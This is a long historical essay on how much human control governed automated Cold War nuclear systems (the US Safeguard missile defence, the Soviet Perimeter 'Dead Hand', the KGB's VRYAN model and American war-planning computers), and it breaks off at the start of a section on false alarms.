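After release, Safeguard's computers selected the targets, matched an interceptor to each and ordered the launch at the time they had calculated, without further human action. *Chapter 4. Safeguard System* states that human actions, "except for system release, are not a sequential link in its operation", and the designers described man as "a controller rather than an operator".

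Officers could still intervene from their consoles. They could hold fire on a particular target, break off an engagement or force an interception that the computer had not planned. They could also control the "launch and burst" of individual missiles, which implies that they could have prevented an explosion even after launch. Another control was called Hostile Identification Enable. The Bell history does not explain it, but the name suggests that an officer had to permit the software to treat objects as hostile, which would have been one more human step before the system could fight.

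The choice of equipment shows that the designers expected little from these interventions. The computers at the radar and missile sites had spare units that could take over after a failure. The release had to pass through the command centre in Colorado, where the senior officers sat, but the centre had a minimal computer with no spares. *Chapter 12* justifies this on the grounds that the centre did not control radars or missiles in flight, so a breakdown there would not materially affect the defence.

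### When the president would have decided

The Bell history is much less clear about when the president would have given his authority. *Chapter 11* notes only that Safeguard needed a faster release than any system the government's nuclear safety committee had reviewed. Earlier Army weapons had relied on the responsible officers being close by, whereas Safeguard's officers were in another state.

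On the timetable for a warning around 1980, Safeguard would have had about 13 minutes to work before the first warheads landed if the president released it as soon as he joined the conference call. If he first decided whether to retaliate, it would have had about six. He would have made both decisions in the same call and on the same evidence.

A president could have avoided this problem by authorizing Safeguard in advance, as Eisenhower had done for air defence. The phrase "after receipt of presidential authority" in the Bell history better fits a decision made during the attack, but it does not rule out permission given in advance. The released part of the 1956 authorization concerns air attack, and it is unclear whether anyone extended it to ballistic missiles.

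Sentinel, the plan that Safeguard replaced in 1969, has caused some confusion about human control. *Chapter 3. Sentinel System* states that, for last-minute defence, a missile site "could act autonomously". In context, this means the site could fight without instructions from the regional and national centres. It had its own radar, and the designers wanted to give authority to the lowest level that had enough data. It is unclear from this wording whether a person at the site would have approved each shot.

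### Untested in battle

Nobody could test Safeguard's decision-making under realistic conditions. Engineers fired interceptors at real targets over the Pacific, but only a few at a time and without nuclear explosions. According to *Chapter 5. Safeguard System Evaluation*, the software in those trials did not include the battle-planning functions, which would have rationed the interceptors and kept one explosion from blinding the radar to the next warhead.

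The engineers tested that part by simulation. One section of the computer generated an imaginary attack and fed it into the radar receiver as false echoes. The section that would fight a real war responded with real launch commands, so a separate unit cut the command lines to the missiles during exercises. This precaution was sensible because the software was supposed to treat a good simulation exactly like an attack. Distinguishing the two depended on the equipment and people around the computer.

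Exercises tested the human part of the chain. According to the U.S. Army, a NORAD exercise in August 1975 confirmed that the command links worked from Cheyenne Mountain through to the missile site. This was evidence that an order could get through, but the exercise did not test whether a president would have given it in time.

### The defence of Moscow

The Soviet Union built its own nuclear-armed defence around Moscow. The first version, A-35, entered service in the 1970s with long-range interceptors. Its successor, A-135, added a large new radar and short-range interceptors comparable to Sprint, and it still defends the city.

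Much less is known about who could authorize the Moscow system's use. Russian descriptions of A-135 generally present detection, tracking and guidance as automatic once the crew has put the system into combat mode. That would be close to Safeguard's arrangement in North Dakota, and it is plausible because a short-range interceptor leaves no time for group deliberation. But public sources do not establish who released the nuclear warheads, whether that person had to act during the attack, or whether officers could veto individual shots. Borrie's exception for missile defence covers the Soviet side too, but it is a general judgement and does not answer these questions. The Moscow system is best treated as a probable second case of Safeguard's arrangement, not as independent confirmation of it.

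### Enabling a system and approving each shot

People arguably kept control of Safeguard, because they decided whether to defend the silos with nuclear weapons and the computer worked out the details. No interceptor could leave its cell until officers had sent two coded messages on the president's authority, and the officers could withdraw that authority. The president would also have known fairly well what he was permitting. Very few harmless objects fall towards North Dakota on the path of a long-range missile, so the computer was mostly deciding which interceptor should meet which warhead. A mistake might have wasted an interceptor or set off a nuclear explosion high over the northern plains, which would have been very serious but would not have been a strike on the Soviet Union.

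The opposing argument is that those details included every nuclear launch. When the president gave his permission, nobody knew which objects the radar would report or how the software would respond to them. Officers could stop individual shots, but they would have had very little chance to do so in a large attack. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each of 100 interceptors would have needed nearly 17 minutes, which is longer than the radar warning would have lasted. He would also have been checking the computer's choices on a display that the same computer produced.

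I̶n̶ practice, the two arguments concern different decisions.

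## Testimony about the Soviet Perimeter system

Safeguard's officers would have authorized the system to fire and then left the fighting to its computers. The Soviet Perimeter system also separated permission from launch, but with far more at stake. Soviet leaders would have switched it on in a crisis, and if an attack then killed them, it would have passed launch orders to all surviving missiles. If no person had to act at that second stage, the Soviet Union had given a machine the decision to launch its whole remaining arsenal. Almost all the evidence comes from the memories of former officers and designers, who contradict each other about whether a person had to act.

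### The reported sequence

The most detailed description comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who helped develop the system and explained it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 article in Wired. Borrie's chapter in Boulanin's volume relies heavily on that article. Put together with what other witnesses recall, the sequence runs as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership sends a preliminary command that switches the system on. The missile forces can now accept a launch order, but nobody has given one.
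2. A network of sensors registers the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors indicate an explosion, the equipment tests the communication links to the General Staff, the military high command in Moscow. If the links work and no further sign of attack appears for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because officials who are still alive can give the order themselves.
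4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes at once to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing everyone who would normally stand above them.
5. The officers launch the command rockets, or they do not.
6. The rockets fly over the country and radio launch orders to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

People act at the first and fifth steps. Everything else follows fixed rules, and Borrie compares it to an automated telephone exchange.

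The third step does most to prevent a launch by mistake. A nuclear accident at a remote base would not meet the system's conditions, because the General Staff would still be on the line. Nor would a broken cable, because there would be no explosion. The dangerous case is a single real explosion that also cuts the links, such as one warhead on Moscow, fired by accident or as a limited strike. How many sensors had to detect an explosion, and how strong a signal they needed, is still secret.

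The evidence is strongest for the command rockets. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, concludes that the Soviet Union very probably deployed them by the mid-to-late 1970s. Each rocket stood near but outside the cluster of missile silos it served. According to one general's figures, the command rockets' silos could withstand roughly twice as much blast pressure as ordinary Soviet silos. Borrie writes that the whole system came into use in 1985, and technical histories of the rocket describe flight tests from 1979 and entry into service in January 1985. The earlier and later deployment dates may refer to different generations of equipment, since the same general also mentioned a system from 1977 that could order missile launches.

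### Eight witnesses

The accounts differ mainly over the fifth step.

| Witness | Position | Account of a fully automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | First deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in charge of control systems | In place, but switched off except in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | Studied, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable |
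| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Senior adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry | In place, with automatic triggers that leaders would unblock in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | Designed, but rejected by the military |
| Bruce Blair, 1993 | American researcher and former launch officer | In place; he later called the system semi-automatic |
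| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | One of the system's developers | Officers in a bunker received the final authority |
| David Hoffman, 2009 | American journalist and author of a book on the subject | Planned, then rejected in favour of a version with officers |
| Pavel Podvig | Researcher on Russian nuclear forces | The system needs a further human action before launch |

The first four spoke to John Hines, a former US Army officer who had worked as a Soviet specialist in the American government. He used the interviews in his doctoral thesis and in a Pentagon study with two colleagues, so the two works are not independent evidence. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) explains that the records are mostly notes because many of the Soviet officials disliked tape recorders, and some of those interviewed early on were not convinced that the Cold War had ended. The researchers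 tried to question people alone so that colleagues would not influence or intimidate them, but this was not always possible.

Korobushin brought up the system himself when Hines asked about Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American policy that included the Soviet leadership among the targets of a nuclear strike. He replied that the directive would have been futile. According to the National Security Archive's *Document 27 Interview with Colonel General*, he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would set off the command rockets even if every leader was dead, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button." Hines remembered that he spoke with some anger.

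Korobushin had been responsible for control systems and should have known what equipment the rocket forces had. But he was telling a former adversary that a plan to kill Soviet leaders could never have worked, which gave him a reason to make the system sound unstoppable. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he answered only that the system was off in peacetime, which leaves open what an earthquake would have done during a crisis.

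Kataev explained the mechanism more fully six months later. He said the command rockets could be launched in two ways. The leadership could order the launch directly if too little time remained for normal procedures. In the second method, which he called Dead Hand, a leader removed a central block, and control passed to automatic triggers at each command rocket. According to Hines's notes, light, ground shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density could each set off a trigger alone. Korobushin had described a much stricter test, which required a combination of signals. Kataev also did not mention any check on whether the General Staff was still alive. If his description was complete, a single explosion near one rocket could have started a launch while the government in Moscow was still working.

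Writers often quote Kataev as saying that the system was "definitely operational by the early 1980s". In the notes, he was answering the question "Were the missiles operational by 1981?", so his answer is good evidence for the command rockets but weaker evidence for the triggers. He is also not fully independent of Korobushin, because he had taken part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office.

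Danilevich gave the opposite account four days after Korobushin's. He said both superpowers had explored automatic triggers, but the Soviet side stopped development because it thought they were too dangerous and unreliable. By some accounts, he added that better warning and faster missiles had made them unnecessary. Danilevich had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret instructions for fighting a war. Iurii Kirshin, a general who had worked on strategy there, told Hines that Danilevich was among the best-informed people in the Soviet forces on strategic doctrine. Kirshin thought Korobushin knew the technology very well but not necessarily the plans it served.

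Kirshin's ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hines had asked him who knew more about doctrine, such as first strikes and limited strikes. Korobushin might well have known more than Danilevich about equipment, including whether engineers had connected a set of sensors to a rocket.

Surikov's account is the most specific, and the most awkward for Korobushin. He told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with its seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Designers have little reason to invent the rejection of their own work, so this testimony deserves considerable weight. Hines thought the rejection probably came after Akhromeev became chief of the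 General Staff in September 1984. If so, this design cannot have been operating in 1981. Akhromeev could have settled the matter, but Hines interviewed him in February 1991, almost two years before Korobushin mentioned the system, and Akhromeev died later in 1991.

Korobushin may have opposed the fully automatic trigger and later described the version with officers as automatic. It would have seemed automatic to a missile crew, because the command rockets could fire the missiles without any action by the crew. But in the published notes, Korobushin, Kataev and Surikov don't mention officers in a bunker, so this is only a guess. Hines found that the trigger probably reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing, but that it was unclear whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Burr and Savranskaya write in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal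 U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) that "several" interviewees reported deployment. Of the four men they cite on the subject, Korobushin and Kataev said it was deployed, while Danilevich and Surikov said it was not.

### Later accounts and two names

The story reached the public in October 1993, when Blair described a Russian "doomsday machine" in the New York Times. According to The Independent, he said that its centre was in a bunker south of Moscow and that a coded instruction from the Kremlin would activate it. Other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair's own experience was with American Minuteman crews, and his knowledge of the Soviet system came from research and contacts. By 2007 he was describing "semi-automatic" retaliation, which was much closer to Yarynich's account.

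Yarynich wrote a New York Times article, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", whose title refers to the human role in the system. He is the best witness for the account in which officers kept the launch decision, because he worked on the system and described its logic in detail. Thompson's article relies on him, and several later writers cite Thompson, so this account has fewer independent sources than published retellings.

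Hoffman says the Soviets drew up a fully automatic system but decided it was crazy. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog and a weak source, carries a closely similar account. In its version, three or four officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They had to confirm that the system was on, that communications with the Kremlin or the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. They could then launch the command rockets.

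Some of the disagreement is about names, so a writer who says that Dead Hand was never built may agree about the equipment with one who says that it is still working. Korobushin, Kataev and Surikov all used "Dead Hand" for an automatic trigger. In the Daily Kos account, Dead Hand is the rejected plan for a fully automatic system and Perimeter is what the Soviets built. Borrie uses Perimeter for the signal rockets and Dead Hand for the larger arrangement that could have used them. He takes this distinction from Podvig, but another chapter of Boulanin's volume interprets the two differently. Burr and Savranskaya use both names for one system.

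The names don't explain every difference between the accounts. Korobushin said no one needed to push a button, but Yarynich said officers received the authority to launch. Yarynich's version fits better with Surikov's story of a rejected design and Danilevich's account of why the work stopped. Most likely, Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic trigger, the military refused it, and the system that entered service left the last step to officers. This conclusion rests on a judgement about conflicting memories, and a single released design document could overturn it.

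### The case for a system that waits

The Soviet leadership had good reason to doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, told Hines's researchers that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He had calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' own institute put the figure at 10 per cent.

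Firing before the enemy's warheads landed required a quick decision. Igor Illarionov, an aide to the later defence minister Dmitrii Ustinov, recalled that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for such an order, and that a meeting of all the top officials would have taken hours. Danilevich described an exercise in 1972 in which officers showed Brezhnev the results of an imaginary American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. They then gave him a button to authorize retaliation. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders took part in no other nuclear exercise before 1990.

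Perimeter let a Soviet leader put off the launch decision. If the warning system reports incoming missiles and he launches at once, he may start a war over a computer fault. If he waits and the report is true, he may be killed and lose most of his missiles before he can retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, because the command rockets will still send the launch order if the attack is real. If the alarm is false, nothing explodes and he switches the system off. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Russian writer on rocketry, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

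Perimeter could have let Soviet leaders wait out a warning of attack, because it could retaliate later, and this is the strongest argument that automation could have made nuclear war less likely. Yet there is very little evidence that they planned to use the system this way, and neither Korobushin nor Surikov described a leader who would wait and rely on it. Korobushin, who ran the control systems, said the Soviet Union had built its forces to fire before the warheads arrived. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before impact. By his figures, the leaders could take 10 minutes to decide, the order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left almost three minutes to spare. Surikov told Hines that the preferred plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust the forces to survive an attack.

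Switching the system on would also have been dangerous. Leaders would have done so when both sides had their forces on alert and everyone was frightened. From then on, one nuclear explosion and a loss of communications would have been enough to pass the launch decision to people who knew almost nothing about the political situation.

Hines also asked Kataev how the Soviet leadership would have responded if two or three American missiles had hit remote bases in Siberia. After a long pause, Kataev said, "I just don't know." A working General Staff could have debated how to respond, but by Kataev's own description of the system, an automatic trigger near one of those bases would have set off a response in seconds.

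### A secret deterrent

A threat of guaranteed retaliation can deter attackers only if they know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so, as Borrie points out, it could not expect the system to make the United States more cautious. He compares this to the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviets build an automatic doomsday machine but delay announcing it because their premier loves surprises.

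Hines recounts that American officials leaked the essence of Presidential Directive 59 so that Soviet leaders would know American missiles threatened what they were thought to value most: their personal power, the Soviet state and its hold on Eastern Europe. Korobushin believed that his side already had an answer, but the Soviet government kept it secret, so Washington had no way of knowing about it. American planners could have concluded that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, when it might have been one of the conditions for it.

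Perimeter was also meant to make a Soviet leader calmer about a doubtful warning, which it could do whether or not the Americans knew about it. This may help to explain why the Soviets kept it secret, although no witness gives that as the reason. Publishing the design would also have shown an attacker which sensors to deceive and which bunker to destroy.

### Officers as part of the machine

If the most likely version of the story is right, only a few duty officers kept Perimeter from being an automatic doomsday machine. Hoffman doubts that their presence made much difference. In a passage that Borrie quotes, he describes each of them as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". He asks why officers drilled to follow the checklist would do anything else once the highest authorities had given permission and all the conditions had been met.

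The objection is serious but probably goes too far. Soviet planners had an automatic design and rejected it because, in the Daily Kos account, they thought it too risky to leave the decision to a computer. They would be unlikely to have staffed a bunker if they expected the officers to add nothing. Even a well-drilled officer may doubt a reading, try another telephone line or find that he cannot bring himself to launch. However, the planners may have wanted officers there only to catch technical faults, and no published evidence shows how they trained the officers or what would have happened to one who refused.

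One case in Eisenhower's 1959 instructions, a confirmed nuclear attack with superiors out of reach, is very close to Perimeter's checklist. But Eisenhower relied on a few senior commanders to understand what he intended and to judge whether the conditions were met. Perimeter relied heavily on sensors to check the conditions and would have given the authority to whoever was on shift.

The three questions about human control give different answers for the two versions of Perimeter.

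In Yarynich's version, a leader had to switch the system on and the officers had to launch the rockets. In the version that Korobushin and Kataev described, the only human act required was switching the system on, possibly hours before anything exploded. That resembles the release of Safeguard, except that Perimeter's weapons would have been aimed at another country.

A leader could certainly decline to switch Perimeter on. Its officers seem to have had permission to launch rather than an order like the one an American missile crew receives, which left them room to refuse. But with a checklist and years of drill, that permission might have felt much like an order.

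The officers would have had far less information than the leader, who could have telephoned his generals, asked about the warning sensors or called Washington. The system would have given the officers authority to decide only when their links to the leadership had failed, so they would have been cut off from almost everyone who could explain what was happening. They might have felt the ground shake, but they would not have known from that who had attacked or whether the war was already over.

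Perimeter's officers may have had more time than anyone else in the chain, because they would have acted after the first explosions and retaliation does not have to be immediate. They would still have worried that a second wave might destroy the command rockets, and nobody has published the time limit, if there was one. On the available evidence, the officers' version of Perimeter meets the first condition for direct human control, perhaps meets the second, and nearly fails the third.

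### Why the United States did not build one

The United States had its own command rockets, one of the main parts of a system like Dead Hand. Borrie writes in a single sentence, citing Thompson's article, that the United States never combined them with such a system for fear of accidents that might lead to nuclear catastrophe. The explanation is reasonable, but it needs support from an American document, such as a proposal that officials considered and rejected. Danilevich's remark that both sides explored automatic triggers suggests that there may have been such a proposal, but he was a Soviet general talking about American research and might easily have been wrong.

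Fear of accidents was probably not the only reason the United States did not build an automatic trigger. It had other ways to keep the launch decision with a person after an attack on Washington. Officers in airborne command posts could launch Minuteman missiles themselves, and Eisenhower had given senior commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. The United States therefore had less to gain from an automatic trigger, which would have carried the same risk of accidental war. The Soviet Union had more to gain because its communications were poorer and it feared a sudden strike on Moscow, but by most accounts even it decided against a fully automatic system.

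### Perimeter today

The best public evidence that the system survives is a statement by Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, who told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in a 2011 interview that Perimeter was operational. He was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in having foreign governments believe him, because the system was no longer secret and could now serve as a deterrent.

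In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, which it did the following year. Presumably he was concerned that such missiles could reach Russian command posts very quickly. His warning supports Karakayev's claim that Perimeter still exists, since a retired general would have little reason to worry publicly about the weakness of a defunct system.

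Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. On 1 August Trump announced that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's taunt is not evidence about the equipment. Neither Karakayev's confirmation nor Yesin's warning establishes whether officers still have to act after the sensors detect an attack and before the rockets launch.

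## Computers that advised leaders and planners

Perimeter would have come into use only after the first nuclear explosions. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a computer model for assessing in peacetime whether the United States might be tempted to attack. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model produced a score, which officials passed to the leaders who could start a war. It was not connected to any weapon.

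Most of what outsiders know about VRYAN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House. The American government released part of the review in 2015. The board's members read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials, all American or British. American agencies learned most details of the model only in 1987, from a source whose identity is still secret. They judged the information reliable a year later, but no Soviet document describing the software has been published.

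### How the model scored the balance

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and had it running before the end of the decade. The agency told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that comparing the two superpowers had become too complicated to do without a computer.

Military and economic specialists built the model around a database of about 40,000 items, each with its own weight. The items covered the kinds of military, political and economic conditions that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

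The software reduced all this to one number. American strength was always 100, and the Soviet score was a percentage of it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives these readings of the scale:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Enough to be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerous inferiority; the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

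The weights and the formula are still unknown, so nobody outside can check how much a missile counted against a bad harvest.

VRYAN measured general strength, so a low score was not evidence that the United States was preparing an attack. A fall in Soviet currency reserves, for example, would presumably have lowered the score, although it had nothing to do with American intentions. Warning satellites, including the one that raised a false alarm in September 1983, were designed to detect missiles in flight. KGB analysts linked a low score to the risk of attack by assuming that an America with decisive superiority might be inclined to strike. They had made that assumption before they entered any data. It was also a poor assumption, at least on the model's own scale, because in 1984 the Soviet Union was 15 points below the safe level and no attack came.

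The Politburo received monthly reports based on the model, though only a few members seem to have taken part in the discussions. The board found no sign that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, or that the armed forces had linked the model to their operational plans. One partly censored passage in the board's review describes the Soviet Union launching a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. If that was the policy, the Soviet Union was five points away from starting a nuclear war, but a score below 40 would more likely have led to a very alarming briefing.

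The board suspected that the number impressed Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is a guess, and no published document shows that the Politburo was subject to automation bias. The leaders also had reasons for pessimism that did not depend on the software. American simulations made to resemble VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required. The remaining 1,500 or so ought still to have been enough to deter anyone. A model that compared the surviving warheads with the war plan would have shown a disaster, even though the country might have looked fairly safe if the model had instead estimated whether an American president would risk 1,500 explosions.

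### Reports that Moscow wanted

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB made looking for signs of such an attack its first priority and set up an institute to decide what its officers abroad should look for. The institute asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers abroad thought the resulting instructions were badly conceived.

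The instructions, also called VRYAN or RYaN, required officers to collect NATO's war plans and information about the American president's airborne command post. Officers also had to watch the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people would move their valuables before a war. The London station later received orders to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From February 1983 it had to report every two weeks, even if it had learned nothing new.

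None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and felt that the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist material to satisfy the demand. The officers still kept reporting, and when a local blood donor campaign began, they included it because blood drives were on the list. Moscow later praised that report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

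The officers could mislead Moscow without lying. Headquarters asked them to report blood drives, and in a country the size of Britain there is always one somewhere. The KGB's field reports normally left out the specific source, so an analyst in Moscow could not tell a newspaper story from a report by an agent inside NATO. The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the reports looked like confirmation, the leaders became more worried, and headquarters asked for more reports.

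Benjamin Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph published by the CIA (1997), similarly concludes that the KGB dropped its usual caution and proper tradecraft in this work. It also finds that the KGB relied heavily on East German intelligence. The KGB had asked the allied services to look for signs of attack, so their reports were not an independent check. Andropov had gone to Prague to complain that the Czechoslovak service was not doing enough. The KGB officer in charge of the programme later described that service's reports on the American civil emergency agency as "priceless".

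According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, even harmless items from public sources ended up in the database. It is unclear how much they changed the score. One blood drive among 40,000 items cannot have mattered much unless it was weighted very heavily. The greater danger was that the KGB decided what to look for, how to weight it and what the total meant. The score could then reflect the KGB's own fears but look to the Politburo like independent evidence for them.

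The influence probably ran the other way too. *A Cold War Conundrum* notes that the KGB used a computer program, by then several years old, for an assessment in early 1981. That was before Andropov's speech and before anyone in London was counting blood donors. Discouraging computer results may have helped to start the search for signs of attack, which then produced more discouraging data.

### The war scare and Able Archer

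Relations between the superpowers were very bad in the autumn of 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, American troops had invaded Grenada, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners believed these missiles could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, although the missiles didn't have the range to reach it.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new release procedures and included messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to a general alert. It could have looked like a real attack to someone who already expected one under cover of an exercise.

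The Soviet reaction was unusually strong. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet commanders stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Moscow also told KGB stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack. American intelligence did not see the large-scale mobilization that most analysts would have expected before a war. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought he chose correctly but by luck, because nobody had told him that the Soviets might be afraid.

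Specialists have argued ever since about how afraid Soviet leaders were. A CIA analysis from December 1983, now at the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. Two formal intelligence estimates in 1984 reached the same conclusion. The board rejected that conclusion in 1990. It believed that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack, and it criticized the estimates for explaining away facts that did not fit. It was more careful about Able Archer itself, writing that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

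The historian Simon Miles makes the most thorough case against the war scare in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from several former Soviet allies. He argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and so could not have sounded an alarm.

- **One witness.** Much of the story that the exercise nearly caused a war goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He told it in four books, which later writers have treated as if they were separate evidence. None of the documents he smuggled out links RYaN to Able Archer.
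- **Soviet silence.** Memoirs by senior Soviet officials do not mention the exercise. Several describe the shooting down of the airliner as the most dangerous moment of the period.
- **Andropov's own words.** In July 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were arming for a war but were "not willing to start" one.

Andropov's remark is hard to reconcile with his speech to the KGB two months earlier. He may have exaggerated to his own officers to make them work harder, or reassured an ally in private. He may also have been unsure. The remark is somewhat better documented, because it comes from an East German record of the conversation, while the speech is known from intelligence reporting.

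The dispute over RYaN is partly about what the name covers. Miles says that in 1983 and for years afterwards it was a "fledgling research and development project", while the board describes a model whose monthly reports were already going to the Politburo. Both could be right if the KGB had a working program for comparing national strength but had not finished the larger system for gathering and sorting signs of attack. But if Miles is right about the whole of RYaN, the board's account of the model is seriously wrong. The KGB archives that could settle this are closed.

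Miles is persuasive on Able Archer, because there is very little evidence that anyone in the Kremlin was close to ordering an attack that week. His evidence is less decisive about the years around it, because the Soviet armed forces shortened their launch times and the KGB sent those instructions to London. Some Soviet leaders and a good many officers probably had a serious fear of an American attack, but that fear probably didn't come close to causing a war in November 1983.

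The model itself probably did less harm than the more dramatic accounts suggest. No published order can be traced to a VRYAN score. The timing also counts against the idea that the score drove the fear. In 1984 the score was down to 45, close to the critical level, which should have made the leaders more frightened if they took it as seriously as the scale implied. But by the middle of that year KGB officers in London and Moscow were already treating the search for signs of attack as a ritual. When a London officer tried to discuss it with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, he got only "a strong Russian expletive".

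### American computers for war planning

American planners used computers mainly to work out how to fight a nuclear war, and much less to predict when one might start. The main American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, assigned thousands of warheads to targets, too many for any staff to plan by hand. For each warhead, planners had to choose an aim point, check that the missile or bomber could reach it, and time the explosion so that it did not destroy the next warhead on its way in.

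A central part of the work was a calculation called *damage expectancy*, the chance that a weapon would destroy its target. In simplified form, it multiplies four probabilities:

damage expectancy = survival before launch × reliability × penetration of defences × destruction of the target on arrival

If each of the four probabilities is 90 per cent, one warhead has about a 66 per cent chance of destroying its target. Adding a second, independent warhead with the same probabilities raises the chance to about 88 per cent. A requirement to destroy that target with 80 per cent confidence would therefore have doubled the number of warheads aimed at it. The computer did not choose the 80 per cent, but a president looking at a finished option would have seen the size of the strike and probably not the requirement that had produced it.

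A full revision of the plan also took more than a year, which was tolerable in peacetime but too slow once a war had begun. An attack might destroy the planning headquarters and many of the weapons in the plan, and the Soviet Union was deploying missiles on trucks and trains that could leave their positions within hours.

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a Pentagon research project of the late 1980s, tried to solve both problems. It aimed to put planning computers where some would survive an attack, and to use the artificial intelligence of the time to turn new reconnaissance into a revised target list for the remaining forces. It was meant to cut work that took months to days or even hours, although the exact saving its designers expected is hard to establish. People would still have approved the plan and given the order. The project seems to have ended in the early 1990s, as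 the Soviet threat receded, without entering service as a system in its own right.

USSTRATCOM, the command that now plans American nuclear operations, pursued the same aim after the project ended. It set separate requirements for "deliberate" and "adaptive" planning in its Strategic War Planning System. Deliberate plans are prepared in advance, while adaptive plans are made or changed as events unfold. Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to speed up adaptive planning by reordering targets as new intelligence arrives. They also describe targeting software that would use the output of other programs, which combine warnings and intelligence into a single picture for commanders. A mistake in that picture could then affect both what a commander believed was happening and the strikes that the staff offered in response.

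### What the leaders could check

The Politburo had a month between VRYAN reports, so speed was not the main difficulty. An American president warned of an attack would have had a few minutes. Politburo members could have argued about the score, asked how the KGB had calculated it, or ignored it, and as far as anyone knows they did not act on it. On the first two tests of direct human control, they were much better placed than a launch crew or the officers in Perimeter's bunker.

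They had less access to the third, an independent source of information. A Politburo member who doubted the score would naturally have asked the KGB, which ran the model, or military intelligence, which was under similar orders to look for preparations for war. He could have compared their answers with what diplomats and foreign visitors said, but in 1984 Moscow told its ambassadors not to obstruct the intelligence officers' work.

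The American planning computers shaped a president's options more than his beliefs about the enemy. In both countries, a person could keep full authority to launch while relying on a model whose assumptions he had never examined. Strategic Command's assurance in 2025 that human judgement will remain final in nuclear decisions does not remove that problem, because the Politburo also had the final say over VRYAN.

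## What false alarms show about machines and people

Officers who watched for missiles had only minutes to decide whether to trust a computer's warning, while the Politburo had a month to consider each VRYAN score. In at least four documented cases, the warning was false. The evidence is best for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which led to several inquiries. The first alarm, at Thule in 1960, is much less well documented, and the account of the Soviet alarm in 1983 comes mainly from Stanislav Petrov, the officer who dealt with it.

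### Four alarms

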